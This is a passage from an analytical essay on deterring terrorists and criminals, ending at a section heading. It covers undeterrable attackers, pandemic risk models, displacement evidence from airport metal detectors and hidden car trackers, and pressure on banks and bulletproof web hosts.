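For someone who expects to die in the attack, the penalty F in the decision rule, pB > C + qF, is close to zero. It may not be exactly zero, because people indifferent to their own lives often care about a movement or a homeland. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) defines a terrorist's motivation as how much they value political goals over other things, such as life, liberty and property. Highly motivated attackers in this sense can still lose a lot if their political goals are set back, but courts cannot impose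 that loss.

Some attackers want the government to retaliate, because an overreaction that kills bystanders can bring a group new recruits. For them F is negative. Suppose retaliation is worth 40 to the attacker and follows half of all attacks. It then adds 20 to the expected value of attacking, which is more than the cost of 10, so attacking is worthwhile even if the attack is certain to fail. Extremist Palestinian attacks on Israelis often came when peace seemed closest, and Trager and Zagorcheva mention a wish to provoke retaliation as one possible explanation.

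They answer that governments can aim retaliation narrowly. After the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics, Israeli agents killed two of the three surviving kidnappers without significant harm to bystanders. But critics pointed to the staff and resources this required, and in 1973 agents in the same campaign shot a waiter in Norway by mistake. It is hard to imagine any government putting that much effort into each of thousands of attackers.

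People who act on impulse, or who feel sure that nobody will catch them, may not fear punishment, but they still have something to lose. A sufficiently obvious and immediate threat might therefore deter them. Impulsive people have probably mattered little in the most complex attacks, because rage seldom lasts through months of preparation. They would matter more if technology cut the preparation to an afternoon.

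The hardest person to deter is one who wants mass death as such. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper on deliberate pandemics, the biologist Kevin Esvelt calls such people zealots. He distinguishes zealots, who want to use a terrible weapon, from extremists, who want one in order to coerce somebody and whom threats can therefore deter to some extent. A zealot may believe that humanity is a plague on the natural world, that mass death will bring about heaven on earth, or that industrial society has to fall. Retaliation is also an empty threat if the attack would leave no government to carry it out.

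Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is impossible when the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed, because the defender has nothing to offer in return for restraint. An attacker with such preferences may stop attacking for a while, but it could be using the time to prepare a larger attack.

### Why a tiny share matters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that there is a small chance that any randomly chosen person would want to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. If only a handful of people have the means, probably none of them has the motive, but among millions some almost certainly do.

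If N people could carry out an attack and a share s of them cannot be deterred, the expected number who cannot be deterred is Ns. If s is one in a million, that is one person for every million who could carry out the attack.

| Capable people, N | Expected number who are undeterrable | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
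| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

A threat that deterred everyone except undeterrable attackers would not change these numbers. These attackers also use up enforcement capacity, which weakens the threat against everyone else.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos extends the argument by modelling how the risk accumulates over time. He assumes that E people or organisations can each end civilization, and that each has the same small probability P of doing so in any year. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. With 10,000 such actors and a P of one in ten million, the median is 700 years, but the cumulative risk reaches 1% after ten years. With a million actors, the median is seven years. P covers folly and incompetence as well as malice, so better training could reduce part of it. Defences reduce E, because Sotos counts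 only actors who could succeed despite them.

Nobody knows what P is. Esvelt thinks 1% would be a "quite conservative" estimate of the annual chance that a zealot would release a virus capable of causing a pandemic, once scientists had publicly identified one. He also thinks about 30,000 people with doctorates have the relevant laboratory skills. If they were the only people who could do it, his figures would imply a P of about one in three million.

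The 1% figure is a judgement based largely on two men. Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist, started the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematics professor who wanted to bring down industrial civilization and wrote about the power of biotechnology. They show that one person can have both the skill and the intent, but two cases are far too few to establish a rate, and mass-casualty attacks have been rare.

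The share s may also rise as capability spreads and N grows. When an attack takes years of training, most people capable of it have careers and colleagues to lose. If the training becomes unnecessary, capable people will look more like the general population, including its most desperate members.

But diffusion can also add attackers who do fear punishment. Brian Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that terrorists have made up for poor technology partly by encouraging self-sacrifice, and that AI will let "relatively uncommitted people" attack from a distance. Someone who attacks remotely expects to survive, and so can fear prison. People who cannot be deterred could become a smaller share of attackers even as their number grows. Fishman's argument is mostly a forecast, and he co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers. An article in CTC Sentinel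 (2026), West Point's terrorism journal, found that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but saw limited evidence that it fundamentally changes terrorism.

### How threats can deter a terrorist group

Trager and Zagorcheva wrote when many American officials and scholars thought deterrence was useless against terrorists. They replied that the sceptics were picturing a suicide bomber moments before an attack. A large attack also needs leaders, financiers, suppliers and recruits, and some are much less committed than the bomber. A financier often has property that a government can find and seize. If the group cannot replace its financiers, deterring them may be enough to prevent the attack.

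Threats can also work better early in a plot, when success is less likely. Someone who would die for a certain success may not be willing to start a project that will probably fail. Planning and recruitment for the attacks of 11 September 2001 began as early as 1996, and the plotters spent the next five years arranging money, visas and flight lessons. Suppose a plotter values success at 100, ignoring any other drawbacks. Just before the attack, when the chance of success is 90%, only an expected penalty above 90 would stop him. At the beginning, when the chance is 10%, an expected penalty above 10 is enough.

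A government can threaten the political aims of even highly motivated groups. Many groups with global connections care most about a local conflict. A distant power can offer to stay out of that conflict if the group refuses to help more dangerous terrorists, and threaten to intervene if it helps them.

The main evidence comes from the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines and opened its camps to fighters from al-Qaeda and the South-East Asian network Jemaah Islamiah. Philippine forces captured its main base in 2000, but it kept fighting. After September 2001 the United States threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organisation, and later to withhold $30 million in aid from its region. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks, and it later gave the Philippine army intelligence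 and operational support against other militants.

Force achieved less against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group nearby. In 2002, more than 4,000 American and Philippine troops took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members, but the group's leadership remained largely intact, and the group moved to another island.

The MILF case is decent evidence that a threat combined with an offer can change whom a group works with, but weaker evidence that threats reduce violence in general. Peace talks had begun years before the American threats, and the MILF had condemned the September 11 attacks, so it may not have needed much persuading. It may also have only partly kept its promise, since American officials were still telling it to cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah in October 2003, almost a year later.

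Trager and Zagorcheva also cite a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged it generally successful, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006, a few months after the article appeared. Limits on a conflict can still be valuable while they last. Sin notes that a government may deter a group from seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons even while trying to defeat it by force.

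Statistical studies have not settled how well ordinary criminal justice deters terrorism. Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues (2023) used data from 28 EU countries and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, could not reproduce the result. His estimates were at least 77.7% smaller, and none was distinguishable from zero once he accounted for missing data. The original study's variable for attack rates was above zero even in countries that had no attacks. According to a later comparison, *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025), findings from a single setting may not apply elsewhere.

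### A person acting alone

Trager and Zagorcheva say their argument concerns the classes of people a group needs, rather than particular individuals. A lone attacker is his own leader, financier and recruit, so the government cannot frighten a less committed partner instead.

Threatening his political aims is also a poor way to deter him. The MILF could order its fighters to stop helping al-Qaeda, and the United States could see whether they obeyed. Nobody can give that order to thousands of unconnected people who share a cause. If a government promises them concessions only if none of them attacks, one person can lose the concessions for everybody, so each has little reason to think that his own restraint will preserve the concessions.

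The same difficulty affects a proposal for deterring several groups at once. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a government threaten to concentrate its resources on whichever group is most dangerous, so that each tries to be slightly less violent than the others. This might work for groups that last for years and watch their rivals, but somebody who plans a single attack and has never heard of the other attackers cannot compare himself with them.

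The point about early stages applies better to individuals, who also have to begin without knowing whether they will succeed. But a tool that cuts five years of preparation to a week leaves the police very little time to detect the preparation. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends towards decentralization and lone-actor violence, in which case the argument for deterring groups would apply to fewer attacks.

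### Whether denial can deter the same people

High motivation weakens denial as well as punishment, because someone who values success enough will accept a small chance of it. Trager and Zagorcheva nevertheless think denial can work against every type of terrorist group. Someone willing to die for a successful attack may be unwilling to die in a failed one. A suicide attacker loses his life whether or not the attack works, so his life is part of C, the cost of trying. If he values success at 100 and his life at only 30, he will not attack if the chance of success is below 30%.

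Remote weapons remove this advantage for the defender. If the same person can attack with a machine that costs him 1, the defender has to push his chance of success below 1% to deter him. He also survives the attack and can try again.

Esvelt sets a much stricter condition, writing that the only way to deter zealots is to advertise credibly that "all possible methods of attack accessible to them will fail". The condition covers all methods because an attacker can choose the most promising one, so blocking nine out of ten may achieve little. Similarly, in a model from *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010), making attacks riskier hardly reduces their number until the deterrent effect passes a high threshold. Home-grown plots are the last to decline in the model because they start so close to valuable targets.

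Taken literally, though, the condition is stricter than the decision rule. An attacker whose best remaining method has a 5% chance of success will give up if that chance is not worth the effort. The condition also doesn't account for some methods being far more destructive than others. If defences lead a zealot to attack with a gun instead of starting a pandemic, they have not deterred him from attacking, but they may have saved millions of lives.

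Some attackers value the attempt itself, because they want to die as martyrs, become famous or provoke retaliation. Call this value A. The rule becomes

pB + A > C + qF

If A is 15, the cost of trying is 10 and there is no chance of punishment, the person attacks even when p is zero, so proof that every method will fail does not deter him. Such proof might help indirectly, because an attack widely known to be hopeless may bring ridicule instead of glory, but a failed attack can still produce a martyr or an overreaction. Esvelt's claim therefore holds for zealots who care only about results, but not for those who also want to be seen trying.

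It also assumes that zealots judge their chances correctly. Suppose 10,000 people would attack if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of success, and the true chance is 1%. If 9,900 of them know this but the other 100 believe the chance is 20%, those 100 will attack and on average one will succeed. A larger population contains more people this badly mistaken. More publicity may not convince them, particularly if they are deluded or think they are cleverer than everyone who has failed. But cutting the true chance to one in 10,000 would reduce the expected number of successes from one to 0.01, even if all 100 still attacked.

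## How attackers respond to visible and hidden defences

An attacker may respond to a defence by switching to another target, method or time instead of giving up. Criminologists call this displacement. The decision rule leaves it out because it compares an attack only with doing nothing.

In the first example, the attack was worth 20 to the attacker after costs. Suppose that attack was on target A, and attacking target B would be worth 15. Any defence that lowers the value of attacking A by more than 5 diverts the attacker to B, and even a perfect defence at A does no more than this. If the attack would do 100 units of damage at A and 80 at B, the defence spares A's owner 100 units but reduces the damage to society by only 20. If the attack would do 150 at B, the defence increases the damage to society by 50.

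More generally, let h be the harm an attack would do at the defended site, d the share of averted attacks that move elsewhere, and h′ the harm that each of those does there. On average, each averted attack saves the owner h but saves society only

h − dh′

### Airport metal detectors

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines what happened to other kinds of terrorism, using quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its method estimates how the number of attacks of each type depends on recent numbers of every type, and tests whether the pattern shifts when a new policy begins. It can therefore link a fall in one kind of attack to a rise in another.

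Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after the metal detectors were installed, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, all increased. Fortifying embassies led to fewer barricade missions in the long run but more assassinations, perhaps because diplomats still had to leave the building. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains this pattern by comparing terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. When one type of attack requires more resources, the groups switch to similar types.

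A later systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's guide to such research, the review found about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant.

Taken at face value, these figures put d close to one. The detectors may still have been useful, because the figures count incidents and are a poor measure of harm. Many hijackings of the period ended with the passengers unhurt, whereas an assassination by definition kills somebody. But a hijacker can threaten hundreds of people at once. The evidence is also thin. Public Safety Canada, summarising the same review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

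The fall in hijackings also cannot be credited to denial alone. A metal detector lowers the chance of success, p, but it also raises the chance of punishment, q, because police are stationed beside it. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, attribute the drop in new attempts to a greater certainty of arrest at checkpoints. Punishment was becoming harsher at the same time. Landes's *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* reports that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost 30 years.

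### Hidden trackers in cars

A thief who sees a steering-wheel lock can choose another car. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, so thieves cannot see it. The police switch it on after the owner reports a theft. The NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall.

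Lojack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and was in 12 markets by the end of 1994. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used this gradual spread to estimate Lojack's effect on theft. They compared 57 large cities between 1981 and 1994, with data on local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. Since the device does not make its owner's car less likely to be stolen, any fall in thefts benefits everybody who parks in the area.

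After Lojack arrived, car theft dropped by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles, although other causes may explain part of these declines. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three Lojack devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to burglary or robbery.

These effects are surprising because only about 2% of cars in an area had the device after five years. Someone who steals a single car can ignore a risk that small, but car theft is largely a repeat business. Although repeated attempts usually favour attackers, here each extra theft raises the chance of taking a car with a transmitter. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, gives the example of a workshop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year to sell their parts. If 3% of cars carry a transmitter, the workshop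 has a 78% chance of receiving at least one, or 95% if it takes in 100 cars. One transmitter can lead the police to the whole operation, and in Los Angeles the devices led them to 53 such workshops.

The decision rule shows what a hidden defence needs in order to deter people who attack only once. Suppose a share g of all targets has a hidden defence that makes an attack certain to fail. The attack is still worth 20 at an unprotected target, but at a protected one the attacker gains nothing and expects to lose 30. An attacker who cannot tell them apart expects

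20(1 − g) − 30g = 20 − 50g

This falls below zero once g exceeds 40%, and then nobody attacks any target. If the defence also guarantees that the attacker is caught and incurs the penalty of 200, the loss at a protected target is 210, and protecting 9% of targets is enough. If the same defences were visible, attackers would go to the unprotected targets.

Hidden defences therefore deter best when attackers lose a lot by running into one. When attackers are anonymous and lose nothing by trying, hidden defences stop attacks on the targets they protect but deter nobody unless they cover every target.

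### The same tracker in plain sight

In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had Lojack. Starting in 2001, Ford installed it free in selected new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare each model's theft risk before and after the programme reached a state, allowing for existing trends.

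The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the service. So d was about 18%, and if all the thefts did equal harm, society kept roughly four-fifths of the benefit. Thefts of other models did not clearly rise, probably because many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts.

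An earlier draft, Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), used a longer run of data and a different statistical model, and estimated that nearly all the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. The gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 18%.

According to the draft, Ford paid for only the first year of service, and about 40% of owners were still subscribers by the time the cars were three years old. Thieves could not tell which ones, and the fall in thefts was about as large as when every car was covered. This fits the idea that a defender can protect a whole group by defending a random part of it, although thieves may also have been slow to learn that subscriptions had lapsed.

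Visible and hidden defences give owners opposite incentives. A visible lock may push thieves towards the neighbours, and because its buyer ignores that harm, they may spend too much. Ayres and Levitt estimate that the buyer of Lojack, a hidden car tracker, receives less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people buy it. They also estimate that in high-crime areas an additional device could bring society benefits worth as much as 15 times its cost. Insurers offered discounts, but these were far smaller than the wider benefit would justify.

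### How often crime moves

Most research on displacement concerns ordinary crime, and it is more encouraging than the study of metal detectors. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in particular situations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 572 tests for side effects in these evaluations. The opposite appeared in 27%, with crime falling among people or places that the measure did not cover.

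| What might change | Tests | Displacement | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

In 13 studies with enough data to compare the effects, the measures generally prevented more crime than they moved to other places. Benefits can spread to nearby areas because offenders do not know exactly where a measure stops. Offenders who hear of extra patrols in one street may also avoid the next.

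These percentages are only a rough guide, because the reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" a side effect, which is a weak standard. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a later review by a British security research centre, found some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, and benefits to others in 30 of 33. Its rates may be higher partly because it counted studies rather than individual tests, and a study that runs several tests has more chances to find an effect.

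Researchers also look mostly at nearby streets, where displacement is easiest to measure. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examines 17 systematic reviews and concludes that measures aimed at particular places do not push much crime into the surrounding area. An offender who moves to another city or switches from burglary to online fraud would not show up in such studies.

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Bogotá that randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but property crime seemed to move to neighbouring ones. According to a University of Chicago summary of the paper, the two policies together could not have reduced total crime by more than 2–3%. Homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5%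 across the city, though the evidence is only suggestive.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion, which would also reconcile much of the other evidence. A casual shoplifter who meets a guard may go home, while a committed terrorist group looks for another method. Offenders also tend to stay with places and techniques they know, and learning new ones takes time. These habits and delays protect society less when attackers can buy a ready-made tool for a different attack, or when they work online and every target is equally close.

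Defences can still reduce crime overall if they become common enough. In the earlier example, protecting A moves the attacker to B, but there may be nothing worth attacking if both are protected. Marginal Revolution's *What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023), a post on an economics blog, argues that making car theft and burglary less profitable makes a criminal career less attractive. People who never take up that career do not commit its other crimes either.

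### Convincing attackers that a defence works

Announcing that a defence is strong proves little, because a defender with a weak one would say the same. Spending heavily on a defence shows commitment but not that the defence works, since an expensive network of sensors may still fail to detect anything.

Evidence of performance is more convincing. A defender can invite outsiders to attack a system and publish how many failed, or publicise real attacks that it stopped. But the details that make a test persuasive may also help an attacker defeat the defence. Lojack's makers put no stickers on protected cars partly because a thief who knows that a transmitter is present can take steps to prevent the car's recovery.

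Suppose 1,000 people would attack if they thought their chance of success was above 30%. The true chance is 5%, but the defender keeps its defence secret and they all believe the chance is 50%. All of them attack and about 50 succeed. If the defender publishes a detailed test of its defence, most give up, but some learn enough from it to raise their chance to 40%. Publication reduces the number of successes as long as fewer than 125 people can do this.

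The people who can use the published information may also be the most dangerous. If there are only ten of them, publication raises their expected successes from 0.5 to 4 while preventing about 49.5 successes by everyone else. Publication is still a mistake if each of their successes does more than about 14 times as much damage as a success by anyone else. Secrecy may therefore be better for a defence against catastrophic attacks, even when publicity would stop more attacks overall.

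Defenders can often avoid this choice by publishing one part of a defence and hiding another. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that remain secure when an attacker knows everything except the key. A car-tracking programme can likewise advertise that it operates in a city without revealing which cars it tracks. Defenders can't safely publish any part of a defence whose strength depends on attackers not understanding it. Attackers can also learn from the announcement of a vaccine stockpile which diseases to avoid.

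Even excellent evidence that a defence works deters only the attackers who see it. A state with an intelligence service may study a rival's defences closely, but somebody planning an attack alone may never read a technical report. If only 60% of 1,000 potential attackers hear about a defence, at least 400 will act as if it did not exist. Metal detectors avoid this problem because every hijacker has to pass through one. Defences inside computer networks and laboratory supply chains are rarely so visible.

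Wider publicity about defences against an unfamiliar weapon can give people the idea of using it. The defender also has to pay for public tests, certification and research into what attackers believe, none of which stops an attack by itself. When most potential attackers are not following the publicity, that money may do more good if spent on the defence itself.

### Whether narrow defences encourage broader threats

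Displacement can also change which weapons attackers develop. One objection to denial is that a defence against a specific threat encourages attackers to widen their range of capabilities instead of improving the one they have. The more general-purpose a technology is, the more easily they can adapt it to get around a defence. Denial would then replace a race to build more weapons with a race to build more adaptable ones, which for some technologies might be worse than having no defence.

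Missile defence is the standard example. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union responded to defensive systems with decoys, manoeuvrable warheads and missiles that carried several warheads aimed at different targets. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, has revived the dispute over missile defence. Queen's University's *Missile defence will not defend Canada* sets out the argument that joining the shield would strengthen Canada's deterrence by denial while rivals such as Russia develop hypersonic weapons.

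The example shows that determined states adapt, but it is weaker evidence that they develop more general weapons. Decoys have little use except against missile defences, and putting more warheads on each missile mostly adds more of the same weapon. Cruise missiles and drones support the objection better, because an attacker can use them against many kinds of target.

Some armed groups adapt as well. *Surviving the Deadly Skies* (2021), a report by the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes how minor states and non-state actors have used missiles and unmanned vehicles to bypass or saturate defences, including in the 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas. Such groups last for years and have people who work on weapons. A person planning a single attack usually lacks the time and skill to develop a new capability, so a narrow defence is more likely to stop that person altogether, unless somebody else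 sells a way around it.

Broadening also lowers the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a specialised method succeeds 50% of the time without a defence and 5% with one, while a general-purpose method always succeeds 20% of the time. The defence makes the attacker switch, so the success rate falls from 50% to 20% rather than to 5%. Society is still better off unless a success with the general method does at least 2.5 times as much harm as one with the specialised method. It could if the general method also lets the attacker reach targets that were out of reach before.

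The objection is weak where attackers would have gained the general capability anyway. Companies are making artificial intelligence more general for commercial reasons, and defences against its misuse probably add little to that pressure. The objection is more plausible for drones, because the need to get past defences directly shapes their design. The objection is also weaker against a defence that blocks a whole class of attack, because switching to another method within that class achieves nothing.

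## Punishing hosts, suppliers and other intermediaries

The main way to keep punishment useful against large numbers of attackers is to put pressure on intermediaries, meaning the hosts, suppliers, platforms and payment firms that attackers depend on. Police who can punish 100 people a month cannot deter 10,000 hidden attackers, but if all those attackers rent servers from the same ten companies, the police have more than enough capacity to punish the companies.

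An intermediary that fears punishment may turn attackers away or make its equipment harder to misuse. Either response makes attacks less likely to succeed or harder to attempt, so threatening intermediaries with punishment leads to denial against attackers. This works on attackers whom nobody has identified, and it can stop some who do not fear punishment.

### Choosing whom to press

Pressure works only if the government can find the intermediary and threaten something it values, such as a licence or a bank balance. The intermediary must also be able to control the attackers, or to recognise and refuse them. And it must be hard to replace, or attackers will go to a competitor.

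As more hosts refuse to serve attackers, it gets harder to stop others from replacing them. Suppose each of 10,000 attackers pays 1 unit a month for a server, and an attack is worth 40 after all costs, including the server. If ten hosts share the business equally, each earns 1,000 a month from attackers, so a certain penalty of 2,000 a month persuades a host to refuse them. Once nine hosts have refused, the tenth can take all 10,000 customers and charge each up to 41, earning as much as 410,000 a month, so the same penalty is far too small to persuade it.

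Closing a host down is a stronger threat, but its effect depends on who the host's other customers are. A host with many legitimate customers can keep their business by refusing attackers, but one that serves only criminals would lose all its income by refusing them, so it has little reason to stop before the police close it.

### States that host armed groups

Governments often press other states to restrain armed groups on their soil. In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), the political scientists Pearlman and Atzili name this strategy and examine Israel's use of it against its neighbours since 1949. They argue that it requires a fairly strong host state, with leaders united enough to put national security first and institutions able to enforce an unpopular decision, whereas governments usually prefer to threaten weak opponents.

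In the early 1950s, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, and Israel retaliated against the Egyptian state. The governments in Cairo wanted to prevent the raids but had too little control over Gaza to do so. After the Suez War of 1956, President Nasser's much stronger regime prevented them. Atzili writes in *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah* that Syria followed a similar pattern. Israeli retaliation achieved nothing there in the 1960s, but threats worked against the stable Assad regime in the 1970s.

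The Egyptian case does not isolate the effect of a strong regime, because the war also showed Nasser how powerful Israel's army was, and United Nations peacekeepers began patrolling the border afterwards. But South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* also finds that the host's strength matters in India's dealings with Bhutan and Pakistan.

In 2006 Israel bombarded Lebanon, a weak host state, and demanded that its government stop Hezbollah. When a minister asked the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, whether the government could do so even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly replied that this "is not my business". Atzili notes that American pressure kept Israel from making the targeting of the Lebanese state official policy, though the army did much of it anyway.

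Hezbollah killed about four Israelis a year in the six years before the war, and 165 Israelis died in the war. Pearlman and Atzili calculate that, at the earlier rate, Hezbollah would have taken almost forty years to kill as many. Their comparison leaves out Lebanese deaths and cannot count any later attacks that the war prevented.

Punishing a weak host can also make it less able to comply, since a government without electricity or fuel will find it harder to police its territory. In New Lines Magazine's *Does Israel Prefer Weak Neighbors*, Sanam Vakil of the think tank Chatham House says militias allied with Iran take advantage of weak states to establish themselves.

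A strong host can arrest people whom foreign police cannot reach, but thousands of unconnected attackers could overwhelm its police too.

The intermediary needs leverage over the target of coercion, but it need not be the attacker's host. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) describes how the Soviet Union forced the United States to coerce Israel in 1973. Few governments have much leverage over a lone attacker, but a bank or a supplier might.

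### The banks behind spam

In 2011, fifteen computer scientists traced the spam business from the email to the delivery of the goods to find where pressure would do the most damage. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages and visited sites that accounted for over 98% of them. Most of the shops they found selling medicines, replica goods or pirated software belonged to one of 45 sales networks, which paid spammers to bring in customers.

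The researchers then tried to buy 120 products, using a different prepaid card each time so they could trace the bank that took the payment. Banks authorised 76 of the orders. Three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%. The researchers measured shares by spam volume because they did not know how much each network sold.

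Sellers who advertised through spam could easily replace almost everything except their accounts for taking card payments. A web address cost under a dollar in bulk, and a server from a host that ignored complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. A new payment account took at least five days to arrange, and the provider usually held back some of the seller's money as security. The researchers suggested that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the few banks that served these sellers.

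Brand owners soon tried something similar. They bought a counterfeit product, identified the bank and complained to the card network, whose rules forbid banks from supporting such sales. In nearly every case, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days. Some of the same researchers kept placing orders until 2012 and compared 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint with 185 that disappeared without one.

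| Result of the next purchase from the same seller | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another, but the medicine sellers were no more likely to stop selling. More of the software sellers stopped, although the last column covers only 16 accounts. The software campaign had pursued every seller and replacement account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once. In November 2011 a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the pirated-software networks had closed.

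Even sellers who survived often forfeited more than $1 million in withheld funds when they changed banks. Their efforts to keep investigators out could also lose them sales. When one pharmacy network began demanding photo identification from new customers, a marketer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others disguised medicines as cosmetics or groceries in their payment records. By the time of McCoy's talk *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, payment firms that served counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

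The pressure therefore has to be continuous. The US Federal Trade Commission's cases against payment processors go back more than two decades, and members of the commission call the processors "crucial intermediaries" in a statement on those cases. This approach also works only on attackers who need card payments. Spammers who tried Bitcoin in 2012 had little success with it, but ransomware groups have since collected large ransoms in cryptocurrency, and someone who attacks out of hatred has no customers to charge.

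### Hosts that welcome criminals

Unlike the banks, "bulletproof" hosts have few honest customers to protect. They rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. One of them, Virtualine, boasted in 2025 that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists" (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). A threat is unlikely to persuade such a firm to screen its customers, because its business is serving those whom others refuse.

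Governments have recently sanctioned several of these firms. In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian web host, and three of its leaders, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). Britain's National Crime Agency, in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), called such hosts "critical enablers" of cybercrime. In July 2026 the United States sanctioned First VPN Service, which hid criminals' locations, and a man who sold tools for disguising malware. European police had taken down First VPN's equipment two months earlier, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

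American sanctions freeze property within US jurisdiction and forbid transactions with the target, so they work largely through law-abiding firms that the host needs, such as banks and the larger networks that connect it to the internet. This makes sanctions useful where arrest is impossible. American prosecutors have charged three leaders of Media Land over attacks that brought criminals about $62 million, but all three live in St Petersburg and Russia rarely extradites its citizens, as Syzov (2026) notes in *The US Accuses Russian "Bulletproof" Web Hosts of Cyberattacks*.

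The case of Aeza, another Russian host, shows how a firm can get around sanctions. The Dallas Express reported that after the United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, it rebranded and moved equipment to Hypercore, a company it had registered in Britain. The American and British governments sanctioned Hypercore in November, according to The Record. Nearly a year later, the digital-rights organisation Qurium concluded in *Sanctioned, Still Connected* that Aeza's supply chain had survived. Antipov (2026) reports in *Seven Troubles, One Rebrand* that the number of internet addresses involved grew from 6,400 to 137,000 in four years. The sanctions were in force for only the last 15 months of that period, so much of the growth may have come before them.

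In October 2026 American authorities seized Virtualine's web address. Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to bulletproof hosts that researchers had tracked that year, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. It is too early to tell how much difference the seizure will make, but Virtualine also traded under at least five other names.

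*A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (Intel 471, 2026) found that the decline of the old dominant hosts had let new ones enter and fragmented the market. Small new hosts may be less reliable, which raises attackers' costs. But putting pressure on intermediaries saves effort only while there are few of them. If 500 hosts replace ten, police who can punish 100 a month will again have too little capacity.

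### Liability for technology

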